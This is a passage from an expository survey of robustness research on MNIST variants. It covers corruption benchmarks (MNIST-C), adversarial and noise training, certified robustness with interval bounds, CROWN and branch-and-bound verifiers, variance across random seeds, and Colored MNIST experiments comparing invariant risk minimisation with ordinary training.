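Computer programs generate the corruptions, so anyone can produce more training images with the same damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibited training on such images for ImageNet-C because they wanted to measure how networks cope with unseen corruptions. Mu and Gilmer tested the effect of allowing it. They took the baseline, already trained on clean digits, and trained it further on the tested corruption alone, on all 31 corruptions, or on all 31 except the tested one.

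| Further training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.21% |
| All corruptions except the tested one | 92.58% |
| All 31 corruptions | 97.60% |
| Only the tested corruption | 99.15% |

After training on a given corruption, the network correctly classified at least 98.58% of the digits with that corruption. This is evidence for semantic invariance because the corrupted images must still contain enough information to identify nearly every digit, although it doesn't prove that people would find them equally easy to identify.

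Training on all the other corruptions raised mean accuracy by only 1.37 points, and the gain came entirely from translated digits. Accuracy on those rose from 56.33% to 87.39%, probably because several of the other corruptions also move ink around. Mean accuracy on the remaining 14 corruptions fell from 93.1% to 92.5%. Accuracy dropped from 96.01% to 85.40% on rescaled digits and from 91.47% to 75.36% on striped ones. The drop on stripes is surprising, because the training images included fully inverted digits, and a stripe inverts part of the image.

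Some of the held-out corruptions also closely resembled corruptions in the training images. For example, the full set of 31 includes plain lines as well as dotted lines and zigzags, and accuracy on zigzags rose by more than four points. This similarity makes the small overall gain more striking.

More varied training data can still help. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained networks on half clean images and half images with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount. They report that this method matched the previous best results on both MNIST-C and ImageNet-C when they carefully tuned the strength of the noise. Results improved further when they trained a second network to produce the most harmful noise. Since both benchmarks include noise, the team checked the other corruptions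 separately and found equivalent results.

### Does the result carry over to photographs?

Adversarial training gives poor results on corrupted digits, but Mu and Gilmer point out that it greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with similar kinds of corruption. Photographs lack the near-binary pixels that make a simple threshold useful, so adversarial training has to change the network in some way other than teaching it to apply a threshold.

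Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a reason to expect that improvement. For a classifier that is a plain weighted sum, they relate the error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the l2 distance d from the clean image to the nearest misclassified one:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, then d is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. On a 28 by 28 image, a typical noisy copy is much further from the original, at 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Even rare errors on noisy copies therefore imply an error very close to the original image, and a method that moves the nearest error further away should also reduce errors on noisy copies. Ford and colleagues found that networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly follow this relation. The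 relation concerns random noise, and does not predict what happens when fog or brightness shifts most pixels in the same direction.

Later evidence on photographs is mixed. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that ordinary adversarial training can match a more elaborate method on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ImageNet network lost a lot of accuracy on several corruptions, and conclude that researchers do not yet agree on whether adversarial training helps. The failure on MNIST-C may therefore not be specific to digits, even if thresholds are specific to them.

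*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) compares digits and photographs for a different kind of defence. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. It also gives a certified radius, an l2 distance within which no change to the image can alter that answer. The table shows the average radius, counting misclassified images as zero, and the accuracy for seven ways of training such classifiers, including the paper's own method, CAT-RS.

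| Training method | MNIST-C radius | MNIST-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C radius | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.629 | 87.0% | 0.343 | 64.4% |
| Stability | 0.641 | 88.2% | 0.302 | 60.7% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 85.9% | 0.447 | 63.7% |
| MACER | 0.665 | 89.4% | 0.409 | 68.8% |
| Consistency | 0.681 | 87.4% | 0.444 | 65.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.689 | 85.9% | 0.446 | 67.7% |
| CAT-RS | 0.693 | 85.7% | 0.475 | 70.1% |

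CAT-RS had the largest average radius on both sets. It had the highest accuracy on photographs but the lowest on digits. Its accuracy lead on photographs is less certain than its radius lead, because the team used only 100 photographs for each corruption at each severity, but the full test set for the digits.

Brightness and fog largely determine how the smoothed classifiers rank on digits. CAT-RS scored 64.5% on brightness and 35.8% on fog, compared with 97.1% and 62.2% for MACER. Leaving out these two corruptions raises SmoothMix's mean from 85.9% to 92.4%, which would put it first instead of near the bottom. The means in this table exclude clean digits, so they are comparable with the plain baseline's 90.68% rather than its published 91.21%. All seven smoothed classifiers have means below 90.68%, although they use a different network from the baseline.

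SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, was less accurate on both digits and photographs than training with Gaussian noise alone.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already warned against relying on small images. They found that results on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones, and MNIST images are even smaller.

### Later uses of MNIST-C

Researchers have since used MNIST-C for more than ranking defences. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a model must tell 8s from 3s in images corrupted by stripes, Canny edges and brightness. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) evaluates a method for adapting networks to corrupted images on digits, photographs and medical slides. The digits were useful because they are simple enough for the researchers to plot the network's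 features in two dimensions. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the severity settings of MNIST-C to create digits with uncertain labels, with LeNet-5 and an MLP among the networks that vote on them. Several of the milder settings caused so little uncertainty that the final benchmark omits them.

The name "MNIST-C" also refers to more than one set of images. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) reports results on a version made by applying the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the digits at five severities. Only six of these corruptions are among Mu and Gilmer's 15, and Zhang's version lacks their translation and Canny edge corruptions. Zhang also uses a different baseline, dividing by the errors of an AlexNet that had learned its convolutional filters from photographs. Relative mCE scores from the two versions therefore cannot be compared.

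Zhang's results also show that relative mCE leaves out how well a network classifies clean digits. The new method, which compares the activity of a fixed random network with a stored pattern for each digit, had the best score, at 34.1%. An MLP scored 52.1% and a ResNet-18 scored 99.9%. But the new method misclassified 11.7% of clean digits, compared with 1.9% for the MLP and 0.9% for the ResNet. Relative mCE subtracts these errors before comparing the networks. A network whose error rose from 12% to 20% would therefore score better than one whose error rose from 1% to 15%, although the first would make more mistakes on both clean and corrupted digits. Zhang acknowledges the trade-off and reports the clean error next to the score. On digits with JPEG compression, the new method's score was negative (−15%) because it made slightly fewer errors on the compressed images than on clean ones.

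Recent work on image corruption often leaves out digits. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses eight sets of corrupted photographs. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies ten corruptions at five severities to handwritten Tamil characters in 156 classes, and divides the errors by those of a VGG-16 baseline. It also separately tests networks on characters from 226 writers not seen in training, so it measures robustness to new handwriting as well as to corruption.

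## Certified robustness and the effect of the random seed

A test on attacked or corrupted digits covers only the altered images that someone has produced. With an ε of 0.1, even a blank pixel can take 26 of the 256 grey levels, so one digit has at least 26⁷⁸⁴ permitted versions, a number with more than 1,100 figures and far too many to test. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a given network correctly classifies every image within ε of a given test digit.

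Certified accuracy is the share of test digits for which such a proof exists. Proofs and attacks approach the true worst-case accuracy from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Even if an attack finds no harmful change, one may still exist. An attempt to prove robustness can also fail on a robust network because the method is too crude or too slow.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained a small convolutional network to be certifiable at ε = 0.1. Its worst-case error at that ε lies between 4.11%, the error under PGD attacks, and 5.82%, the proven upper bound. With ordinary training, the same architecture had an error of 81.68% under PGD attacks and a trivial upper bound of 100%.

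The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be even wider. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, includes a network trained on PGD attacks that classified 98.97% of test digits correctly under such attacks at ε = 0.1. Its certified accuracy is reported as roughly zero because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each. Another network, trained for certification, had a certified accuracy of 98.26% and an accuracy under attack of 98.27%, which left only about one digit in 10,000 undecided. The first network may be about as robust as the second, but its robustness is unproven.

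### Bounding one layer at a time

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method of proof. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. Each range has a centre μ and a radius r. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer of weighted sums:

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and |W| the weights without their minus signs. The radius needs the absolute weights because an attacker can move each pixel in either direction, so a negative weight widens the range as much as a positive one. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of the range.

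As an example, an invented network has two input pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and two hidden units, a and b, with ε = 0.1. The margin m is the logit for the true digit minus the logit for its only rival. The answer is safe if m stays above zero.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| a = 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
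| b = x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| m = a − b − 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

Both hidden units stay positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. IBP's ranges for them are exact, but its range for the margin is far too wide. Substituting the formulas for a and b gives m = x₁ − 0.2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the network is robust here, but IBP cannot prove it. Its lower limit of −0.2 combines the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 0.6, and no single image has both values of x₁.

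The same thing happens at every later layer, because IBP treats the units as if an attacker could set each one separately. The radii also add up without cancelling, so in a layer with 200 inputs of equal radius and weights of average magnitude 0.1, the radius grows twentyfold.

CROWN is slower but avoids much of this loss. It works back from the output to express the margin in terms of the pixels, as the substitution did, and it is exact in the example. But if a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, CROWN has to replace the ReLU with straight-line bounds, which makes the result somewhat loose again.

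Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a loose bound can still work well if the network is trained to suit it. For each training digit, the program computes the worst logits that IBP allows and includes them in the loss:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst logits)

where κ is between 0 and 1. It raises ε gradually from zero, because the bounds are very loose at first.

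Networks trained this way can become specialised to IBP. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) checked one at ε = 0.3. They proved with IBP that its error could not exceed 10.68%, but with CROWN, usually the tighter method, they could only prove a limit of 65.26%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network.

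### Branch and bound, and why verifiers are tested on digits

When the bounds leave a digit undecided, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. The verifier drops the cases it can prove and splits the others again, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided ReLUs could produce more than a billion cases.

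The computation needed for verification explains much of the appeal of small digit networks, which have only 784 inputs and relatively few ReLUs. Robustness within ε is also an easy property to state. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, limits the running time. In 2025, the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* using the example of an MNIST classifier, one image, an ε and a time limit. The competition has also moved beyond digits, and its 2025 benchmarks included networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet photographs.

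A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero for a timeout. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an image that demonstrates it. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, won in 2025.

### Certified accuracy since 2017

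The best proven bound on MNIST error at ε = 0.1 that Wong and Kolter knew of before their own network was 35%. Their method used linear bounds on each ReLU, and a faster version followed in 2018. Gowal and colleagues then introduced IBP training, which Zhang and colleagues combined with CROWN to make CROWN-IBP. SABR later applied IBP to a smaller box around an adversarial perturbation found by PGD. *CTBENCH* and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) each retuned several of these methods.

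| Method | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line limits (2017) | 94.2% | – |
| Straight-line limits, faster version (2018) | 96.3% | 56.9% |
| IBP (2018) | 97.1% | 91.8% |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| IBP, retuned (2024) | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| SABR, retuned (2024) | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| IBP, retuned (2026) | – | 94.0% |

At ε = 0.3, IBP raised certified accuracy by about 35 points in 2018, and all later work combined has added about two. Part of that later gain may come from better proofs, because Zhang and colleagues checked their MNIST networks with fast bounds, while the figures from 2024 and 2026 come from verifiers that could run for minutes on each digit.

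Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos gave four methods the same tuning budget and got very similar results from them. The highest certified accuracy they list for MNIST came from plain IBP, the oldest of the four. They think IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on this benchmark, and advise readers to treat further claims of progress with caution. Their figures may be slightly too high, because they followed the field's custom of tuning on the test images. On CIFAR-10, tuning on separate validation images gave worse results in almost every case.

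It is also unclear whether a higher score at ε = 0.3 would be an improvement. Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits suggest that a classifier that always agreed with people would score only about 74% within this limit, so a certified accuracy of 94% almost certainly includes digits whose label should change when they are altered this much.

Certified accuracy is much lower on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it is only about 35%, even though the perturbation limit, ε = 8/255, is about a tenth of the one used for digits.

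### Ten networks that differ in their seed

Most recent gains on MNIST are fractions of a point, so it matters how much retraining the same network changes its certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test digits, with a limit of five minutes per digit.

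| ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, or about six digits in 10,000. Le and Cao compare the spread in robustness with the largest gain reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and the survey lists none of the papers as giving confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing, because a different seed could change the score by more than the claimed gain.

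The spread is largest at 0.007 partly because about half the digits are certifiable there. At a much smaller ε, every network would pass on nearly every digit, and at a much larger one they would all fail. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001, so a network that could withstand changes just 0.001 larger than another would score about 30 points higher. On the usual pixel scale, 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level. The networks trained from different seeds may therefore differ only slightly in robustness, with the large spread in scores due to the choice of ε.

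### Does the spread apply to certified training?

Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, which does not make a network easier to certify. Wong and Kolter had found that an ordinary digit network could be certified only up to an ε of about 0.007, the value at which Le and Cao saw the largest spread. The surveyed papers propose ways to improve certified robustness, so their networks may vary much less.

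For one of those papers, there is direct evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues achieved the 9.85-point gain by reducing the certified error on CIFAR-10 from 55.88% to 46.03%. Their appendix reports five training runs for each of ten MNIST networks at four values of ε. The standard deviation of the certified error was never more than 0.9 points, and at ε = 0.3 it was between 0.06 and 0.6. These standard deviations measure the variation that Le and Cao say the surveyed papers leave out, though they are not confidence intervals and don't cover the CIFAR-10 experiment that produced the gain.

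Robustness also falls much more slowly in these networks as ε grows. The certified error of one CROWN-IBP network rose from 4.13% at ε = 0.2 to 7.02% at 0.3 and 12.59% at 0.4. That is at most 0.06 percentage points per 0.001 increase in ε, compared with about 30 points for Le and Cao's networks. A small difference in robustness between seeds would therefore hardly affect the score.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained their tuned networks with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. At 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A gain of 9.85 points would be far larger than that, and a gain of 2.04 points nearly three times as large, but the difference between 93.8% and 94.0% on MNIST would be well within the variation between seeds. Le and Cao's advice to report this variation is therefore sound for the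 small recent gains on digits, even though their figure of 28.9 points is too large for such networks.

These estimates apply to IBP-based methods, but some of the surveyed papers use others, such as smoothed classifiers. Certified training can also fail badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 network designs with one IBP setting, the median certified error was 75.59%, but the worst was 97.93%. A few such failures among repeated runs would produce a large spread.

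Le and Cao's result is harder to interpret because their scores count only the digits for which the verifier found a proof within the time limit. If it proves 54 digits out of 100, finds counterexamples for 10 and times out on 36, the network's true robustness could be anywhere from 54% to 90%. Some seeds may have produced networks with more undecided ReLUs, which take longer to verify but are no easier to attack. Le and Cao chose a five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN solved few further problems after that point in the 2025 competition, but the competition used different networks. Counting counterexamples and timeouts separately would show how much of the spread in scores comes from differences in robustness and how much from the difficulty of the proof.

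Le and Cao point out that robustness varied 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy, but stopping training at a fixed test accuracy had made the accuracies nearly equal by design. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time, in which case they differed in more than their seed. Training every network for the same number of passes through the data would remove both problems.

### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

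Le and Cao also tested whether the networks that did best on some images did best on others. They split the 100 digits into two halves, counted the certified digits in each, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten networks. It was 98.9% at ε = 0.006, 98.6% at 0.007 and 96.6% at 0.008. The differences between the networks therefore do not depend on which digits were in the sample. However, the two halves are very similar, since students wrote all 100 digits.

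They repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, which a network had to classify as showing frost or not. They reduced the images to the MNIST format of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and stopped training at 84% accuracy.

| ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 41.6% |
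| 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 45.5% |
| 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 57.6% |
| 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

A seed's advantage carried over far less well on the frost images, and Le and Cao conclude that it cannot be relied on. The smaller spread between seeds on those images may explain much of the contrast. With only 50 images in each half, chance could move a network's score by about 7 points. That is much less than the 28.9 points between digit networks, but more than the 5.9 points between frost networks at ε = 0.0006, so the halves would often rank the frost networks differently even if some seeds really were better. Ten networks are also too few to measure a weak correlation precisely, and the standard 95% confidence interval around the 31.1% correlation runs from about −40% to 79%. Verifying several hundred frost images per network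 would show whether the advantage really fails to carry over.

Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification, because the seed then becomes one more setting tuned on the test images. This is a serious problem when comparing training methods, since a method tried with more seeds would tend to look better. It matters less to someone who needs a single robust network, because each certificate is a proof about that network. That person could train ten networks, choose the one with the most certificates, and verify it again on new images to get an unbiased score.

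## Coloured digits: a misleading cue that changes between training and test

A network can also fail because its training images contain a misleading cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not afterwards. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand may learn to recognise the landscape instead of the animal, and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a version of this problem built from MNIST with colour as the misleading cue, to test a training method meant to ignore such cues.

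### Colouring the digits

The task has two classes instead of ten. Arjovsky and colleagues prepared each image in three steps:

1. Give the image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour the digit to match the resulting label (green for 0, red for 1) with a fixed probability, and use the other colour otherwise.

The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. Each set with its own colour rule is called an environment.

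If the two training sets are equally large, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy on all three sets, because a quarter of the labels no longer match the digit.

The best possible classifier for the training data gives the same answers as colour alone, even if it also uses shape, because colour is the stronger clue whenever the two conflict. For a green 7 in training, the shape favours label 1 by 3 to 1, but the colour favours label 0 by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The probability of label 1 is then about 0.35, so the best answer is 0. The design depends on the flipped labels, because without them shape would identify nearly every label and colour would be the weaker clue.

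### Invariant risk minimisation

The baseline is ordinary training, which this literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training images and minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate and looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. In its practical form, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

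where Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies every output. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

The penalty is easy to calculate for a rule that outputs c for one colour and −c for the other, with labels of −1 and +1 and a loss of half the squared error. The derivative is c(c − r), where r is the share of images whose colour matches the label minus the share whose colour does not. Since r is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, only c = 0 removes both penalties. For a similar rule based on shape, r is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 removes both penalties.

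| Rule | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | Total penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0098 |
| Shape only, c = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Always output 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The colour rule has the lower loss, so the shape rule has the lower total objective only when λ exceeds about 24. With a small λ, IRM behaves much like ERM.

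If the colour had matched 90% of the labels in both training environments, a colour rule with c = 0.8 would have had no penalty either, and IRM would have chosen it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, describes this dependence on differences between environments as crucial, so it deliberately varies the strength of the misleading cues in its training sets.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained MLPs on the coloured digits, with ten runs per method.

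| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than guessing on the test set. Its training accuracy was above the 85% achievable using colour alone, so the network had probably also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of the network trained without colour, though its test accuracy varied more between runs than ERM's, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.6.

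This result required a suitable λ, and Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain how they chose it for the digits. In their other experiment, on artificial numerical data, they tuned λ on one of the training environments.

### The same comparison under one protocol

Two of the four inventors of IRM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then tested it again. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a program that compares ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven image collections. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

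DomainBed holds out one environment at a time, trains networks on the rest and tests them on the one held out. Besides Colored MNIST, it includes Rotated MNIST, whose six environments contain digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. The networks therefore see rotated digits in training, unlike the networks in the 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three such rules:

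- Training environments: hold back a fifth of the images from each training environment and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Left-out environment: leave out each training environment in turn, test on it, choose the settings with the best average accuracy, and retrain on all the training environments.
- Test environment: choose the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the hidden environment itself.

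They do not consider the test-environment rule valid for benchmarking, because it uses data that a method is not supposed to have. They included it to show what the methods could do with better selection, and limited each method to 20 looks at that data.

| Data used to choose the settings | Reversed colours, ERM | Reversed colours, IRM | Rotated MNIST, ERM | Rotated MNIST, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
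| Training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Left-out environment | 10.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

On the original Colored MNIST test, IRM's 50-point lead over ERM shrank to 0.1 points when researchers chose settings using only training data, and to 35 points when they had access to the test environment.

The published averages for Colored MNIST under the training-environment rule, 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM, make the failure look less complete than it was. They include two tests in which the reversed colours were part of the training data. Colour was then linked to opposite labels in the two training sets, which made it nearly useless overall, so ERM learned the shapes and scored about 73% on each test.

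Rotated MNIST hardly separates the methods. Under the training-environment rule, all nine averaged between 97.9% and 98.1%. ERM scored about 99% when the held-out angle lay between training angles, but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75, which lay outside the training range. Its average of 98.0% beat the best published result of 97.2%, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all the MNIST digits, whereas earlier studies used only 1,000. They write that competing methods might also improve under these conditions, so here too the baseline's training recipe affects the comparison.

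### Why selection fails on the coloured digits

Under the training-environment rule, the held-back images contain the same misleading colours as the rest. A network that uses colour scores 85% on them, while even a perfect network that ignores colour scores at most 75%, so the rule selects the network that will fail. IRM did produce good networks, and the test-environment rule selected them from the same 20 training runs.

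The left-out-environment rule also failed, and it worsened results that had been good. When the 90% environment was hidden, ERM's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 46.0%. The training data then consisted of the 80% environment and the reversed one. A network that learns the colour rule of one of these scores only 10% or 20% on the other, less than the 50% scored by a network that has learned nothing. The left-out-environment rule therefore probably selected settings under which training barely worked.

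The failure of both rules shows that IRM's success on the digits depended on information about the test set, at least under the selection rules tried. IRM may still be able to ignore colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that any selection rule relies on an assumed relation between training and test data, which nobody can check in advance. Later work has mostly accepted selection using training data alone. *PGrad* (2023) calls validation on the training environments the popular setup, though it tries two random combinations of settings per test environment instead of 20.

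IRM's advantage under the test-environment rule did not extend to photographs. Averaged over the hidden environments, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, its results ranged from 0.1 points above ERM's to 5.6 points below. The averages over all seven, 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM, are close only because IRM's gain on the coloured digits offsets its losses elsewhere.

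One explanation is that Colored MNIST is an unusual problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that its environments change how the image relates to the label, while those of the other collections mainly change what the images look like. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well when the labels are people's descriptions of what they see, because that relation is usually stable. They saw more use for IRM where the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. By that argument, IRM should have little advantage over ERM on DomainBed's photographs, and its success on coloured digits is little reason to prefer it for ordinary image classification.

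### Theoretical objections and replies

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments IRM needs. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while others, called environmental features, can relate to it differently in each. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features.

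Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, the colour, and two training environments. It does not fit the linear model exactly, but by these numbers it is about as easy as such a problem can be. A photograph may have hundreds of features that vary with the place, the light and the camera.

For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a classifier can nearly minimise the IRM objective and match the ideal classifier on the training data, yet behave like one trained with ERM in environments far from the training ones. If the correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is almost zero. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. In the 2019 experiment, the trained classifier did much better than this when the colours were reversed.

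Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. Their guarantee covers only linear cases and needs more environments as the number of parameters grows. They called it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure of IRM that more training environments would not fix. They reduced each coloured digit to two binary values, its shape class and colour. With the original probabilities, the practical form of IRM works and uses only shape. They then flipped 10% of the labels instead of 25%, and made the colour match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The table gives the squared-error losses when the penalty is strictly enforced.

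| Classifier | Loss in the two training environments | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRM had a higher test loss than ERM. Shape is now a stronger cue than colour, so all three classifiers make the same predictions and are 90% accurate. They differ only in confidence, so comparing their accuracies would not reveal IRM's higher loss.

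The failure occurs because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. When shape and colour agree, the IRM classifier's outputs correspond to a confidence of 97.8%, but it is right on 97.3% of such images in one training environment and 96.4% in the other. When they conflict, its confidence is 64.7%, but it is right 69.2% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. It is therefore overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel, so no common rescaling reduces the loss and the penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a classifier that still depends on the environment could satisfy both parts of their objective, and this example shows that it can.

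According to Kamath and colleagues, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that IRM can beat ERM only when the kinds of input in the environments largely overlap. The coloured digits meet this condition because every environment has all ten digits in both colours. Photographs of cows would meet it less well if one environment came only from Ireland and the other only from India.

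*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, a method related to IRM, and compares the two under two optimisation procedures. On one version of Colored MNIST, IRM's test loss was 0.69 with either procedure, while MRI's was 0.66 with one and 0.64 with the other. ERM had a loss of 1.44, and an ideal reference had 0.58. A network that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. With one of the procedures, IRM had that loss in training too, so it apparently didn't rely on colour because it hadn't learned anything. MRI's improvement over a constant guess was small on this version. The improvement was much clearer on a second version, where MRI's best test loss was 0.29, against 0.47 for IRM.

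*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a more favourable account of IRM. Both ERM and IRM improved as the training environments differed more, and IRM gained more on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Such methods were least reliable with little variety and little data.

### A cue that the designer knows

Researchers chose the colours in Colored MNIST, so they know which cue is misleading, how strong it is and how well a classifier could do without it. When reversing the colours cuts accuracy from 87% to 17%, reliance on colour is the only plausible cause. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained in the ordinary way will use a misleading cue if that cue predicts the training labels best. It can also show whether a method stops a network from using the cue, and how much accuracy is lost as a result.

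Such conclusions are rarely possible with natural images. One DomainBed dataset contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Under the training-environment rule, ERM correctly classified 47.2% of photographs from unseen locations and IRM 47.9%. The networks may have relied on vegetation, lighting, camera angle or a combination of these, but nobody has labelled those cues. The highest achievable accuracy is also unknown, so 48% could be far below it or close to it.

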